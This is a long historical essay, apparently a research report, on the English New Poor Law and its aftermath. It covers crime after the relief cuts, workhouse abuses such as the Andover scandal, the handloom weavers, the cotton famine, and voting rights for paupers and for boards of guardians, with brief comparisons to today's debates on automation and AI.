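Some people who lost relief appear to have stolen instead. In *Welfare Cuts and Crime*, Melander and Miotto (2023) used annual relief spending and criminal charges for 52 English and Welsh counties from 1820 to 1842, and more than 250,000 individual charges from 1828 to 1840 to separate the types of crime. They calculate that the New Poor Law led to about 2,700 more non-violent property crimes a year, mostly offences such as larceny and poaching, a 17.2% rise from the level before the reform.

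Counties set relief together with the rest of their budgets, so Melander and Miotto, like Clark and Page, relied on the Act's deeper cuts in places with high spending. For every extra £1 a head that a county had spent before 1834, its spending fell by an extra £0.50 afterwards. They therefore tested whether crime rose more in the generous counties. This method, difference-in-differences, works only if crime in generous and frugal counties would otherwise have followed the same path. The generous counties were more agricultural and closer to London, so Melander and Miotto controlled for both. Crime in the two groups had moved in parallel before 1834 and diverged straight after the Act.

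| Type of charge | Extra charges per 1,000 people for each £1 a head cut from relief | Average charges per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| All crimes | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Non-violent property crime | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| Violent property crime | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Crimes against the person | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Non-violent property crime, May to September | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Non-violent property crime, October to April | 1.33 | 0.59 |

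The average county spent only £0.47 a head, so a cut of £1 a head is just a unit of measurement. A more realistic cut of £0.10 a head would have added about 0.11 charges per thousand people, roughly a tenth of the average for all crimes. Almost all of the increase was in non-violent property crime, as one would expect if people were stealing because they were short of food or money.

Farm work was scarce outside summer, but the cuts' effect on theft was only about a third larger per month then than in summer, and it was no larger relative to the usual amount of theft in each season. Melander and Miotto stress that the effect was about twice as large outside summer, but they are comparing a seven-month total with a five-month one. Their better evidence that need drove the theft is that, outside summer, the cuts had a stronger effect in years when farm wages were unusually low.

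All of these figures count charges, because nobody kept national records of reported offences before 1857. If magistrates and victims had become quicker to prosecute, charges would have risen without any more theft. Melander and Miotto check for this using larceny by servants, which clerks recorded separately. Domestic servants rarely received poor relief, and the cuts had no effect on larcenies by servants, so a general turn towards prosecution cannot explain the increase. Farmers may still have become harsher towards labourers in particular.

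The effect began to fade after five years. Melander and Miotto speculate that this was because relief spending recovered slightly from about 1838 and because many offenders were by then in prison or overseas. Courts acquitted about a quarter of those charged between 1828 and 1840, imprisoned around half and transported a fifth to penal colonies. The Royal Commission had reasoned that a man who refused the workhouse must have some other way to live, which for some men was theft.

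Britain has seen a similar pattern recently. *The Unintended Consequences of Welfare Reforms* (d'Este and Harvey, 2024) uses the gradual introduction of Universal Credit, a stricter benefits system, to estimate that it caused around 35,000 burglaries and 25,000 vehicle crimes in England and Wales.

### Inside the workhouse

People who accepted the workhouse depended on it for their bed, food, clothes and work. Shave's *Great inhumanity* describes how staff separated them by sex and age, much as in a prison, and how the food and work were deliberately dull. Many inmates were children, whom the reformers had never accused of idleness. Studies of workhouse populations put the share under 15 at between a third and 45%, and the Poor Law Commissioners thought in 1839 that half of inmates were under 16.

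The official workhouse diets were not starvation rations. An 1844 medical review of *A Treatise on Food and Diet* reported that the Commissioners' six approved diets gave able-bodied men an average of about 25 ounces of solid food a day and women nearly 22, while a farm labourer probably ate no more than 20. The gap may have been smaller, because the workhouse figure included potatoes and the labourer's covered only bread and meat. Inmates also depended on the workhouse master to serve the official diet.

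In 1836 the guardians at Andover in Hampshire chose the least generous of the approved diets, according to *Andover, Hampshire*, a history of the workhouse. The master, a former sergeant-major called Colin McDougal, gave the inmates less than that, and locked up any man who tried to speak to his wife at mealtimes. The men's main job was to crush old bones into fertiliser with a 28-pound iron rammer. Boys of eight or ten did it too, in pairs, because one boy could not lift the rammer.

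In 1845 a guardian named Hugh Mundy heard that hungry men were eating the marrow and gristle. He and two colleagues questioned ten inmates, and eight admitted it, the MP Ralph Etwall told the Commons (Hansard, *The Andover Union*). The rest of the board did little except suspend the work in hot weather, so Mundy went to the MP Thomas Wakley, who raised the matter in Parliament. Inmates later gave evidence to a select committee. Charles Lewis said he had been very hungry but his stomach would not take the marrow (The Peel Web, *The Andover Workhouse scandal, 1845-6*). Samuel Green, aged 61, said he had eaten "stale and stinking" meat. He did not complain about the quality of the workhouse food, but said "all I wanted was a little more".

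McDougal had broken the rules, but the system made that easy. According to The Victorian Web's *Report from the Select Committee on the Andover Union*, the chairman of the guardians had not visited the workhouse since 1840, and the Commission's regulations let a master turn away anyone who arrived unannounced, including guardians. Some guardians also bought the ground bones for 17 to 19 shillings a ton, when the usual price was up to 23 or 24, so they profited from the work they were meant to supervise.

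McDougal resigned in September 1845, and the Commissioners banned bone-crushing. They also forced their own investigator, Henry Parker, to resign, which turned a local scandal into a dispute about how they ran the system. The committee's report of August 1846 criticised McDougal, the guardians and the Commissioners. Parliament then let the Commission's powers lapse and in 1847 replaced it with the Poor Law Board, which answered more directly to MPs, but the workhouse test remained. The Andover guardians appointed a former prison officer as the next master and dismissed him three years later for "taking liberties" with female inmates.

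It is hard to say how common such abuses were. The historian David Roberts counted the cases reported between 1837 and 1842 by *The Times*, which opposed the New Poor Law. His totals, as listed by Shave, include 32 unreasonable punishments, 24 inadequate diets, 16 separations of husbands and wives and seven alleged murders. Some of the stories were exaggerated or false, and Roberts saw the cases mainly as proof of how well the law's opponents publicised abuse. Ursula Henriques replied that the reports showed a climate of opinion in which abuse was more likely.

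The paupers' own letters give a less sensational picture, and perhaps a more reliable one. Paul Carter and Steven King searched 15% to 20% of the volumes of correspondence between the unions and London and found about 3,500 letters of complaint from paupers, other poor people and their advocates (*The girl was chained to the wall*, Who Do You Think You Are Magazine, 2026). Most cases concern what they call "petty tyranny", everyday acts of spite or neglect that never reached the newspapers and often followed a pauper's objection to a rule or decision. Not all the writers were inmates. In February 1842 Thomas Henshaw, an unemployed framework knitter from Derbyshire, wrote that he, his wife and their three children had been without food for five days, although he had applied for relief twice. Letters of complaint leave out people with nothing to complain about, so they cannot show how many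 inmates were treated this way.

Some workhouses gave people things they could not have bought outside. All were supposed to teach children, when the law did not require parents outside to send theirs to school. The quality depended on the teacher. At Fareham in Hampshire in the winter of 1836–37, the schoolmistress put incontinent boys of four and five in ankle stocks and made them wear caps with the word "Dirty" on them, while the master beat them and cut their food. After a parliamentary inquiry, the Commission issued separate rules for punishing children in 1841.

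Medical care improved more. Shave traces the General Medical Order of 1842 partly to another scandal, at Bridgwater in Somerset, where officials had neglected sick paupers and a boy had died. She calls the order ground-breaking because in it the state first accepted responsibility for providing the poorest with a doctor. Standards were still very low in London in the 1860s. According to Montefiore's *Metropolitan Poor-Law Infirmaries and Medical Teaching*, the city's workhouses had 111 paid day nurses and three paid night nurses for 8,360 sick inmates. Untrained paupers did the rest of the nursing. *The Metropolitan Workhouse Infirmaries* describes Marylebone as an exception, with an energetic medical officer and several visiting physicians and surgeons.

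An Act of 1867 then let London's guardians build separate infirmaries, which had resident doctors and trained nurses. By 1898 *The Pauper Sick in London* held that only general hospitals were comparable. Bethnal Green's infirmary had 650 beds. *Workhouse Infirmary Management* (1901), published in a medical journal, gave the reasoning. It still upheld less eligibility, but argued that harsh treatment could not deter old age or illness, and that many of the sick would be good workers again if cured. Boyer attributes most of the growth in real relief spending per head between 1876 and 1914 to medical care.

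### Stigma and the fall in claims

While care for the sick improved, other help became harder to get. The Crusade Against Outrelief of the 1870s restricted relief even for old people, whom the 1834 report had wanted to exempt. Boyer describes how the Charity Organisation Society, founded in 1869, helped persuade the guardians to adopt the policy. It argued that easily available outdoor relief destroyed the self-reliance of the poor, and repeated the reformers' old prediction that most applicants would refuse the workhouse. Few unions resisted a policy that promised both better morals and lower taxes.

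The number of people on outdoor relief fell by 33% between 1871 and 1876. If most of those who came off it had still needed help and had accepted the workhouse, the workhouses would have filled. Boyer's figures imply that the number of people inside them fell slightly, from about 147,000 to about 136,000, while the total on relief dropped by 288,000. The Society had correctly predicted that people would stay away, but, as in 1834, their refusal was weak evidence that they could manage. Some had probably found jobs in the boom of the early 1870s, though the official count does not separate them from people who went hungry.

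Practice still varied widely. In 1893 more than 70% of paupers in Liverpool, Manchester and Birmingham received relief in an institution, while most in Leeds, Bradford and Newcastle received it at home. Heritage (2022), in *The geography of old age in late-Victorian England and Wales*, notes that even among the elderly poor, most received their payments at home.

Before 1870, according to research by Lynn Hollen Lees that Boyer summarises, much of the working class regarded relief as an entitlement, though they rejected the workhouse. By the end of the century most workers saw any poor relief as shameful, and many went to great lengths to avoid asking for it. The authorities knew this, and in 1886 the Local Government Board urged towns to set up public works for the unemployed when trade was bad and said the work should not carry "the stigma of pauperism".

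Claims fell partly because of stigma, but also because some workers had become more secure. Friendly societies, clubs whose members paid in and drew money when they were sick or injured, grew quickly in the second half of the century, and trade unions offered similar insurance. Few of their members ever needed to apply for relief.

The best check comes from York, where the social researcher Seebohm Rowntree measured poverty directly. He counted 7,230 people in "primary poverty", meaning their household's income was too low to buy the bare necessities however carefully they spent it. Only 3,451 people in the city received poor relief at any point in 1900. Even if all of them were in primary poverty, the other 3,779 people Rowntree counted received no relief that year.

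## What happened when there was no work to be found?

The workhouse test rested on the idea that an able-bodied man who refused the workhouse had some other way to live, usually a job. Senior and Chadwick were thinking mainly of farm labourers. According to Boyer's *The Economics of Poor Relief in Industrial Cities*, a chapter of his 1990 book, their commission saw outdoor relief as a rural institution, although it also mattered a great deal in the manufacturing towns of the north-west. When trade collapsed there, thousands of people in one town could lose their pay within weeks, and deterrence could not push them into jobs that did not exist. Most of them, though not the handloom weavers, could at least hope that the mills would reopen.

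### The handloom weavers

From the 1770s machines made cotton yarn cheap, which at first helped the people who wove it by hand at home. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so thousands took it up, including spinners whom the machines had displaced. In the best years, roughly 1780 to 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Weavers' average weekly pay then fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to 8s. 3d. in 1820 and 6s. 3d. in 1830, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). A parliamentary committee estimated that a week's earnings bought little more than a third as much food in 1818–25 as in 1797–1804.

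The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame, cannot account for all of the early fall in handloom weavers' pay. Britain had about 14,150 power looms in 1820, compared with 240,000 handloom weavers. The number of weavers had grown by 56,000 since 1806 while their pay more than halved, so too many people were probably competing for the work before machines took much of it. Machines took over in earnest in the 1820s. By the middle of the decade, a boy minding two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a man weaving at home, and by 1833 at least 100,000 power looms were running.

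By 1820 factories paid better, at about 10 shillings a week, but there were still 200,000 to 250,000 handloom weavers in the early 1830s. The historian David Landes thought they were too attached to their independence to leave. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that as part of the explanation, but point out that there were few other jobs. In 1820 the cotton factories employed 126,000 people, only 11,000 of them in weaving, and most early factory workers were women and children. In Bolton, 1,500 of the 6,000 handloom weavers had no work in 1826, and another 1,500 had half their usual amount.

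The House of Commons Select Committee on Emigration came to a similar view the next year. Its report, reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, described distress "bordering upon actual famine" across much of Lancashire and parts of Cheshire, Yorkshire, Cumberland and Scotland. The committee doubted that a revival of trade would bring back the weavers' work, and thought other trades were too full to take them. Relief funds in many places were nearly exhausted because the poorest ratepayers now needed help themselves. The committee proposed sending just over 1,200 families, between six and seven thousand people, to North America for £75,000. A relief charity offered a third of the money if somebody else could find the rest. Even if every emigrant had been a weaver, the scheme would have removed less than 3% of the weavers.

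The parishes topped up the wages of those who stayed. William Cunningham's history *The Industrial Revolution* quotes an investigator named Henderson, who reported in 1833 that parishes in the weaving districts generally gave an allowance to able-bodied weavers with more than two children under ten. The allowance raised the family's earnings to 2 shillings a head per week, or in some places 1s. 6d. Weavers earned a known price for each piece of cloth, so the parish could work out what a man would earn if he worked steadily and pay only the difference between that and the minimum. A lazy weaver therefore lost money, and Henderson thought the arrangement drove many to work "beyond their powers". Such allowances were unknown at Oldham in 1824, but by 1833 weavers were the only able-bodied men there who received permanent relief.

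The weavers asked for better pay rather than relief. The MP John Fielden sponsored a minimum wage bill in 1835, which failed, and Hansard records a motion in December 1837 for laws to raise the weavers' wages or cut the taxes on what they had to buy. By then the government had set up a Royal Commission on Hand-Loom Weavers, which reported in stages until 1841. It did not lead to a minimum wage or a programme of support. In Cunningham's summary of the outcome, the most useful way to help the weavers was to get them out of a decaying trade, and that was a matter more for individuals and charities than for the state. He approved because he thought the trade was already doomed. That may have been a good reason not to prop up handloom weaving, but it did not help a fifty-year-old weaver whose trade was ending.

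### The slumps of the 1840s

Mill workers had better prospects, and guardians treated them differently. In *Poor Relief, Informal Assistance, and Short Time During the Lancashire Cotton Famine*, Boyer (1997) quotes the clerk of the Bolton union, who said in 1841 that the mills were working half time and that workers of every kind had been applying for relief for two years because they could not live on their earnings. Where the guardians could establish a family's earnings, they topped them up to 2s. 3d. per person, even though the 1834 Act was meant to stop parishes from topping up wages.

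The central authority did not force the workhouse test on places where there was no work. Its Labour Test Order of 1842 let them support unemployed men at home in return for work. Some guardians argued that even this was degrading, because men who had lost their jobs through no fault of their own had to work beside "idle and dissolute paupers". When the Poor Law Board tried in 1852 to forbid relief to men in employment, local boards across the industrial north-west protested so strongly that the Poor Law Board rewrote the rule. The new version banned relief only while a man was earning wages, so he could work for half the week and draw relief for the other half. Boyer concludes that for three decades after 1834 workers and relief officials in Lancashire blocked every attempt to end outdoor relief for the unemployed.

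Their motives were partly humane and partly commercial. Manufacturers used the Poor Law as a form of unemployment insurance, laying workers off or cutting their hours when orders fell, while relief covered part of the lost pay. Like the grain farmers in winter, they expected to need the same workers again. Few employers had that reason to care what happened to handloom weavers.

People could still go hungry before relief came. The historian H. M. Boot, whose work Boyer uses, estimated that Manchester factory workers in the slump of 1847–48 waited about six weeks on average after losing their jobs to receive relief. In the meantime, they used up their savings and borrowed. Some unemployed people got no help even then, like the framework knitter Thomas Henshaw, who wrote his letter during the earlier slump. No national count of the unemployed exists for these years, so the share in his position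 is unknown.

### The cotton famine

In 1861 the American Civil War began to cut off Lancashire's supply of raw cotton. The mills had been using more than 40,000 bales a week, but in the worst seven weeks of 1862, from late August to mid-October, they used fewer than 7,000. Boyer used cotton consumption as a stand-in for unemployment, which nobody recorded, and compared it with weekly counts of people on relief in 23 unions in Lancashire and Cheshire. The number of people on relief rose from 47,039 at the start of November 1861 to 83,559 by late February. The rise slowed when cotton supplies recovered a little, but a further 161,738 people joined the relief rolls between mid-July and early December 1862. Towns that depended on American cotton suffered most. By September 1862, 15% of the population was on relief across Ashton-under-Lyne, Blackburn and Preston, compared with 4.3% in Bolton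 and Wigan.

In the last week of that December, 248,000 people were receiving outdoor relief, about twice as many as were in all the workhouses of England and Wales on a typical day in 1861, according to national figures. The guardians therefore could not have applied the workhouse test to them even if they had wanted to.

The economist Lynne Kiesling argued that the workers avoided the Poor Law for as long as they could, living on savings, family help and charity for up to fourteen months. But her figures for able-bodied people on relief covered only two weeks in each year. Boyer's weekly counts show relief starting to rise about four to six weeks after each sharp drop in cotton use. He estimates that the typical cotton worker had less than £3 in savings, which would have kept a family of four for about four weeks, and that pawning belongings or moving in with relatives might have added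 a few more. Most families could not have put off applying for relief for long, even if they wanted to.

Relief was meagre. Guardians and charity officials agreed that a person needed about 2 shillings a week to stay healthy, but at the height of the cotton famine the guardians spent less than 1s. 6d. a head, somewhat less than in earlier slumps. Even 2 shillings a head would have given a family of four only 8 shillings a week, about half of what the historian Michael Anderson reckoned such a family needed. When charities pressed the guardians to pay more, they replied that this would mean an "oppressive increase in the rates". The poor rate fell largely on property that depended on the cotton trade, so the tax base shrank as the number of claimants grew. Many families lived on both relief and charity, and the chairman of the Ashton guardians said that surely nobody had expected his board's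 payments to be enough. Workers on short time did worse than in the 1840s, because few now received relief to top up their wages.

Some of the men worked for their support. Marx complained in *Capital Volume One* that towns set destitute mill workers to road-making and other useful public works for less than the towns would have paid their regular workmen, who then had to compete with the mill workers. He also quoted a factory inspector's report that outdoor work on Preston Moor had made the men look healthier. Both may well have been true. Useful work was better for the men than a pointless task, but the more useful it was, the more easily it could replace somebody else's paid job.

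Not all the mill jobs came back. Marx cites official returns in which the number of cotton workers in the United Kingdom fell from 451,569 in 1861 to 401,064 in 1868, while the number of spindles rose by about 1.6 million. Owners had used the crisis to install faster machines. Some of the workers whom the guardians had treated as temporarily unemployed had lost their jobs for good, and nobody could have known which ones in 1862.

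### Where the test held

Poor Law unions did not always relax the workhouse test when work was scarce. After the Crusade Against Outrelief in the 1870s, they kept restricting outdoor relief through years of high unemployment. Trade was bad in 1886, yet fewer people were on poor relief than in 1871. Boyer gives the number of people relieved and the share of them in workhouses and other institutions, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

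| Year | People on relief on a typical day | Share in institutions (%) | People in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 1,037,000 | 14.2 | 147,000 |
| 1886 | 781,000 | 23.2 | 181,000 |
| 1911 | 886,000 | 35.1 | 311,000 |
| 1921 | 627,000 | 35.7 | 224,000 |
| 1926 | 1,331,000 | 17.7 | 236,000 |
| 1936 | 1,472,000 | 12.6 | 185,000 |

The guardians could keep refusing relief outside the workhouse in the 1880s partly because towns' public works hired some of the unemployed. In 1905 Parliament required large cities to set up "distress committees" that provided temporary jobs. Unemployed people without a place on these schemes or insurance from a friendly society or trade union had to manage alone or enter the workhouse, and the relief figures do not show how many there were.

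After the First World War, unemployment was high and lasted for years. In 1920 Parliament had extended unemployment insurance to nearly all workers except the self-employed, farm workers and domestic servants, but many people who did not qualify or had used up their benefits turned to the Poor Law. The number on relief reached 1,449,000 in 1922, almost twice the 1914 figure, and averaged about 1.38 million from then until 1938. Between 1921 and 1923 outdoor relief grew by 1,051,000 people and indoor relief by 21,000, so about 98% of the increase was outside the workhouse. To take everyone into the workhouse, the guardians would have needed nearly six times as many places as they were using in 1921.

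Real spending per head more than doubled between 1921 and 1936. Some boards, most famously Poplar in east London, paid more than ministers wanted.

Guardians dropped the workhouse test in the 1840s, the 1860s and the 1920s, when more people needed help than the workhouses could have held. They kept it in the 1880s, when public works and private insurance met some of the need. Guardians who dropped the test did not always drop the principle behind it, that relief should be worse than a working wage. During the cotton famine, they let people stay at home but paid them much less than they needed. Just before the famine, a spinner in one of the lower grades earned about 14s. 5d. for a four-day week, while a family of four on relief could typically expect 7 or 8 shillings.

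### Did relief trap the weavers?

*Speenhamland, automation and the basic income* (Pitts, Lombardozzi and Warner, 2017), an article in the political journal *Renewal*, argues that a payment too small to live on comfortably may be worse than none. It describes the Speenhamland system as a prototype basic income for workers whom machines had displaced. In this account, employers could pay handloom weavers very little because the parish made up the rest. Cheap labour gave employers less reason to buy machines, so the weavers spent decades in a losing competition with the power loom that they might otherwise have escaped sooner. The article warns that a low basic income could do the same today by keeping people in bad jobs at wages just low enough to compete with automation. It recommends combining any such income with stronger unions and looser restrictions on them.

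The main difficulty is that Speenhamland scales were used mostly in the grain-growing south and east, while the cotton weavers lived mostly in Lancashire and its neighbours, and in western Scotland. In 1831 Lancashire spent 4s. 5d. per head of population on relief, the lowest of the fifteen counties in Boyer's table. Berkshire, where Speenhamland is, spent 15s. 9d. The article also cites Boyer on how relief discouraged labourers from moving to the cities, but he was writing about farm workers in the south.

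That does not quite dispose of the argument, because Henderson also found wage subsidies in the weaving districts, though they were smaller in scope than the Berkshire scales. The article's evidence that they kept the trade alive comes from Marx, who quoted a statement that the competition between the hand loom and the power loom was "maintained out of the poor-rates". Pitts and colleagues attribute the statement to a report, and say that Marx was working from the Royal Commission on the Poor Laws. But Marx's own footnote cites an 1834 essay, which quoted a single witness, the rector of Wilmslow in Cheshire, answering questions from the Emigration Committee in 1827. The rector knew the district, and he reasoned sensibly that without parish supplements to their wages, some weavers would have had to refuse the lowest pay, and the power loom would have spread faster.

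Parish allowances cannot have been the main cause of the weavers' distress, because it began without them. Weavers' pay had already fallen by more than half by 1820, and the Oldham parish was still not paying them allowances in 1824. Their numbers were also growing fastest before the subsidy became common. Scottish weavers were in great distress as well. Cunningham notes that in the slumps of 1819 and 1826 they depended on large charitable funds, to which the rich gave more than they would have in England, where the Poor Law provided so much relief. This charity may have helped to keep them at their looms, as allowances did in England.

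It is unclear what other work the weavers could have found. The committee that heard the rector's evidence also concluded that other trades were full. Without allowances, some weavers would have left sooner, and many of those would have become destitute sooner. The relief system did make leaving harder by tying a family's right to relief to one parish. A payment that people kept wherever they lived and whatever they earned would have avoided this problem and the drawback of making relief depend on earnings. The article is more convincing when it says that people on a bare subsistence income have little room to refuse bad work, especially if they cannot organise.

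### Wages and power

Acemoglu and Johnson also stress power, using the example of the economist David Ricardo. In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* retracting much of this. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers probably changed his mind, since he sat on the Commons committee on the Poor Laws at the height of their protests, but nobody has found a statement from him that settles the question.

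Acemoglu and Johnson explain that productivity can rise without wages because employers base pay on how much one more worker would add to output, which economists call the marginal productivity of labour. A machine that takes over a task can raise output per worker while reducing what an extra worker would add. Wages recover if the cheaper product creates enough work elsewhere, as cheap yarn did for weavers in the 1780s, or if new technology creates new tasks for people. Acemoglu and Johnson say that new tasks became widespread only after about 1850, with railways, heavy industry and the repair, design and clerical jobs that came with them.

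Workers must also be able to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832, fewer than one man in ten could vote. The law stopped workers from bargaining together, while factory owners in the same district agreed not to hire people who had quit another mill. Between 1806 and 1820, the real wages of cotton factory workers fell by about 10%, even though cotton was the country's fastest-growing industry. Average real pay across the whole industry, including weavers, roughly halved.

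Estimates of how much real wages rose across the British economy between 1770 and 1833 range from 8% to 40%, depending on which wages and prices a historian uses, though most series show little growth until well into the 1810s or later. Citing the same period, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) warn in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that living standards may plummet for the average worker for forty years. The evidence does not support a warning that strong, because average wages mostly stagnated. Living standards collapsed among the weavers, who lost both their trade and any means of forcing others to compensate them for it.

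Acemoglu and Johnson recommend steering AI towards new tasks for people and away from automation and surveillance, which they believe societies can still choose to do. Their advice assumes that there will be tasks worth giving to people. Ricardo considered the alternative in an 1821 letter, writing that if machines could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour. In that case new tasks could not raise wages as they did after 1850, and people would have to rely on political power to get a share of what the machines produced.

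## Who had a vote on poor relief, and did it matter?

Most people on poor relief had little political power. For much of the nineteenth century, a man who had recently received relief could not vote in parliamentary elections, and the guardians who ran relief locally were elected under a system that gave landowners the most votes. Parliament ended the weighted voting in 1894 and the ban on pauper voters in 1918. Spending on relief rose after both changes, partly for other reasons, and in the 1920s ministers took control of some of the boards of guardians that spent the most.

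### The parliamentary vote

Under the Reform Act of 1832, a man could not vote in a borough, usually a town with its own MPs, if he had received poor relief or parish alms in the previous year. Officials drew up the electoral register annually, so a man who received relief for a fortnight could lose his vote for a year. Salmon notes in *Who could vote?* that, as an unintended consequence, a man might lose his vote by accepting any charity or public aid, even a free vaccination. The Reform Act of 1867 extended this rule, known as pauper disqualification, to voters in the counties.

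In the early decades few poor men had a vote to lose. To qualify under the main borough franchise, a man had to occupy property with a rental value of at least £10 a year, pay the poor rate on it and pay a shilling to register. According to Spychal's *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?*, at most 20.8% of adult men in England were registered at the 1847 election. The true share was lower because some men were registered in more than one constituency.

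Lees estimates that about 10% of the population received relief each year between 1850 and 1870, which gives a rough upper limit on the number affected. If adult men received relief at the same rate as everybody else, and those on relief were as likely as other men to qualify for a vote, the rule would have disqualified about 2% of adult men, or some 90,000 in England and Wales in 1851. The real number must have been far smaller, because a man who could afford a £10 house rarely needed relief and the rule did not yet apply in the counties. The rule probably mattered most in a few old boroughs, such as Coventry and Lichfield, where voting rights from before 1832 survived and about half of all adult men could vote.

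As more working men gained the vote, the rule that took it away from men on poor relief threatened more of them, and Parliament began to make exceptions. By the 1880s many people who would never have entered the main workhouse were using its medical services. According to Higginbotham's *Poor Relief Disfranchisement*, the Medical Relief Disqualification Removal Act of 1885 let a man keep his vote if medical care was the only help he had received from the poor rate. He still lost his vote if he accepted bread or money while he was too ill to work.

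By 1911 about six in ten adult men had the vote, and 886,000 people in England and Wales were on relief on a typical day. An MP told the Commons in 1928 that women and young people made up three-quarters of recipients, so about a quarter were probably men. That is about 220,000 men on a typical day, and perhaps twice as many over a year. If six in ten of them would otherwise have qualified to vote, the rule against voting while on relief disqualified fewer than 300,000 men, or about one for every twenty electors. This estimate is probably too high, because some men had received only medical relief, which did not disqualify them, and many others would have failed the rules on residence and housing. The rule could have swung close contests in poor constituencies, but it can hardly have decided who governed the country. It may also have discouraged men from asking for help, but nobody counted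 those who went without relief to keep their vote.

Section 1(4) of the Old Age Pensions Act of 1908 provided that drawing a pension would not take away anyone's right to vote. In July 1910 the MP Lewis Haslam asked whether that would still be true once local rates paid part of the cost. John Burns, the minister in charge of the Poor Law, replied that the source of the money did not affect the Act's express provision (Hansard, 1910). Two old men could therefore live on similar small sums from public funds, and only the one whose money came from the guardians would lose his vote.

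Parliament abolished pauper disqualification in the Representation of the People Act of 1918, which also gave the vote to most women over 30 and nearly all men. A conference of MPs and peers had recommended keeping a milder version, but the Commons dropped it. The House of Lords then tried to restore some disqualification, but the government persuaded the Commons to refuse. The Conservative MP Roger Lumley later recalled that the government had objected on practical grounds, because clerks would have had to mark the register with new symbols to show who had lost a vote (Hansard, 1928). Ministers admitted at the time that they were unsure whether to keep disqualification for local elections, where recipients would be choosing the people who set their relief.

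### The vote for guardians

The guardians decided who received relief and how much, within the central authority's rules, so the vote for guardians mattered more to a poor family than the vote for Parliament. *Reform of the Poor Law Electoral System, 1834-94* (Brundage, 1975) describes how the Act of 1834 distributed these votes. A landowner had one vote for land worth £50 a year and another for each further £25, up to six votes at £175. A tenant had one vote for land worth up to £200, two for up to £400 and three above that. An Act of 1844 gave tenants the same scale as owners. Someone who owned the land he farmed could vote in both capacities, so from then on one man could cast up to twelve votes.

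Nassau Senior had wanted the system to favour owners even more. The original bill put tenants and owners on the same voting scale, but he persuaded Lord Althorp, the minister in charge of it in the Commons, to limit tenants to one vote each. The House of Lords then gave the larger tenants their second and third votes. Senior's preference fits his view that many farmers liked using relief to subsidise wages, though Brundage does not say this was his reason.

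Other rules favoured property. Magistrates sat on the board without being elected. A guardian had to occupy property above a certain value, which the Poor Law Commissioners could set as high as £40 a year. They often chose £25, which excluded most ratepayers in many parishes. Landowners who lived elsewhere could vote by proxy, and there was no secret ballot, so a landlord could find out how his tenants had voted. Most of the time nobody voted, because few seats were contested. In the 1870s the figure was one in 21 across England and Wales and one in five in Lancashire.

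The Local Government Act of 1894 ended most of this. Each elector now had one vote and cast it in secret, anyone on the electoral register could stand, and magistrates lost their automatic seats. As a concession, boards could appoint up to four extra members, but by 1908, 425 of the 643 boards had appointed nobody. The Act did not give the vote to people on relief, so it mainly benefited small ratepayers, including many working people who might need relief one day or had relatives who already did.

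### What happened to spending after 1894

Economists' standard prediction, the Meltzer–Richard hypothesis of 1981, is that when poorer people gain power, spending should rise most where incomes are most unequal. If the state taxes all incomes at the same rate and shares the money out equally, anyone on less than the average income gains the tax rate multiplied by the gap between the average income and his own. In an invented town where the average income is £60 a year, a voter on £50 pays £2.50 under a 5% tax and gets back £3, a gain of £0.50. If a few rich residents raise the average to £80, he gains £1.50 from the same tax.

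Chapman (2026), in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality*, tests this with yearly figures for poor relief spending from 1884 to 1905, about ten years on each side of the 1894 reform. After the reform, spending rose more in places where incomes had been more unequal beforehand. It rose less where landowners had held political power, which suggests that they kept some influence after losing their extra votes. Labourers could now vote in secret, but a landowner might still own their cottages and employ many people in the village.

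The 1894 voting reform provides the most direct evidence that political power changed how much the poor received. Parliament imposed it on every union at once, so no union adopted it because local opinion was already becoming more generous. The explanation can also be tested, because the effect should appear in unequal places and only after 1894.

Comparing places does not give the reform's total effect, because it misses any rise that happened equally everywhere. Unequal places may also have changed in other ways in the 1890s, such as having populations that aged faster. The Act made several changes together, so Chapman cannot separate the effect of equal votes from the effects of the secret ballot and the removal of magistrates.

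Higher spending also did not necessarily mean better terms for each person. Medical care accounted for most of the growth in spending in these decades, and Boyer's figures suggest that outdoor relief, given outside institutions, did not revive on any scale. About 600,000 people received it on a typical day in 1886 and 575,000 in 1911, while the population grew by about a third. Pensions explain part of the fall, since they had taken some old people off relief by 1911. Still, the new boards seem to have spent more without abandoning the restrictions of the 1870s.

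Votes for the poor did not raise every kind of spending. In a separate article on nineteenth-century towns, Chapman found that spending was highest where the electorate was neither very narrow nor very wide. Where national reforms gave poor residents the vote, towns collected less tax per head and spent less on public goods. He concludes that votes for extremely poor households can hold back investment in essential infrastructure. The two results are compatible if poor voters judged each kind of spending by what it would do for them. A new sewer raised their rates or rents at once but benefited them slowly, while poor relief went to people like them and cost richer ratepayers more.

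A minority could get its way on a board of guardians. In the 1890s, the socialist George Lansbury and four like-minded colleagues sat on the 24-member board at Poplar in east London. Lansbury wrote that the five of them "managed to dominate the proceedings", because a few persistent people who know what they want can usually get it. Brundage adds that Albert Pell, a guardian who campaigned against outdoor relief, succeeded in the same way.

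### Poplar after 1918

Once people on relief could vote for guardians, Lansbury no longer had to rely on persistence alone. Labour won control of Poplar in 1919, and its guardians paid some of the most generous relief in the country. But they had to find the money in one of London's poorest districts, where property was worth little. A given rate raised far less than in Westminster, and a higher rate would have fallen on people nearly as poor as those it helped.

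In 1921 the council asked the government for help, and the government refused. According to Interwar London's *The Poplar Rates Rebellion (1921)* (2023), the council then stopped collecting the part of the rates that paid for London-wide services. It ignored a court order to resume, and almost all the councillors went to prison for contempt, the men to Brixton and the women to Holloway. They spent six weeks there and had a great deal of popular support.

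The councillors won, and Parliament changed the rules of the Metropolitan Common Poor Fund, through which London's districts shared some of the cost of relief, so that richer districts helped to pay for outdoor relief in poorer ones. By the late 1920s Westminster was paying about £883,000 a year into the fund and the City of London about £874,000. People on relief had nothing of their own to withhold. The councillors succeeded because their voters had put them in charge of collecting money that the rest of London needed.

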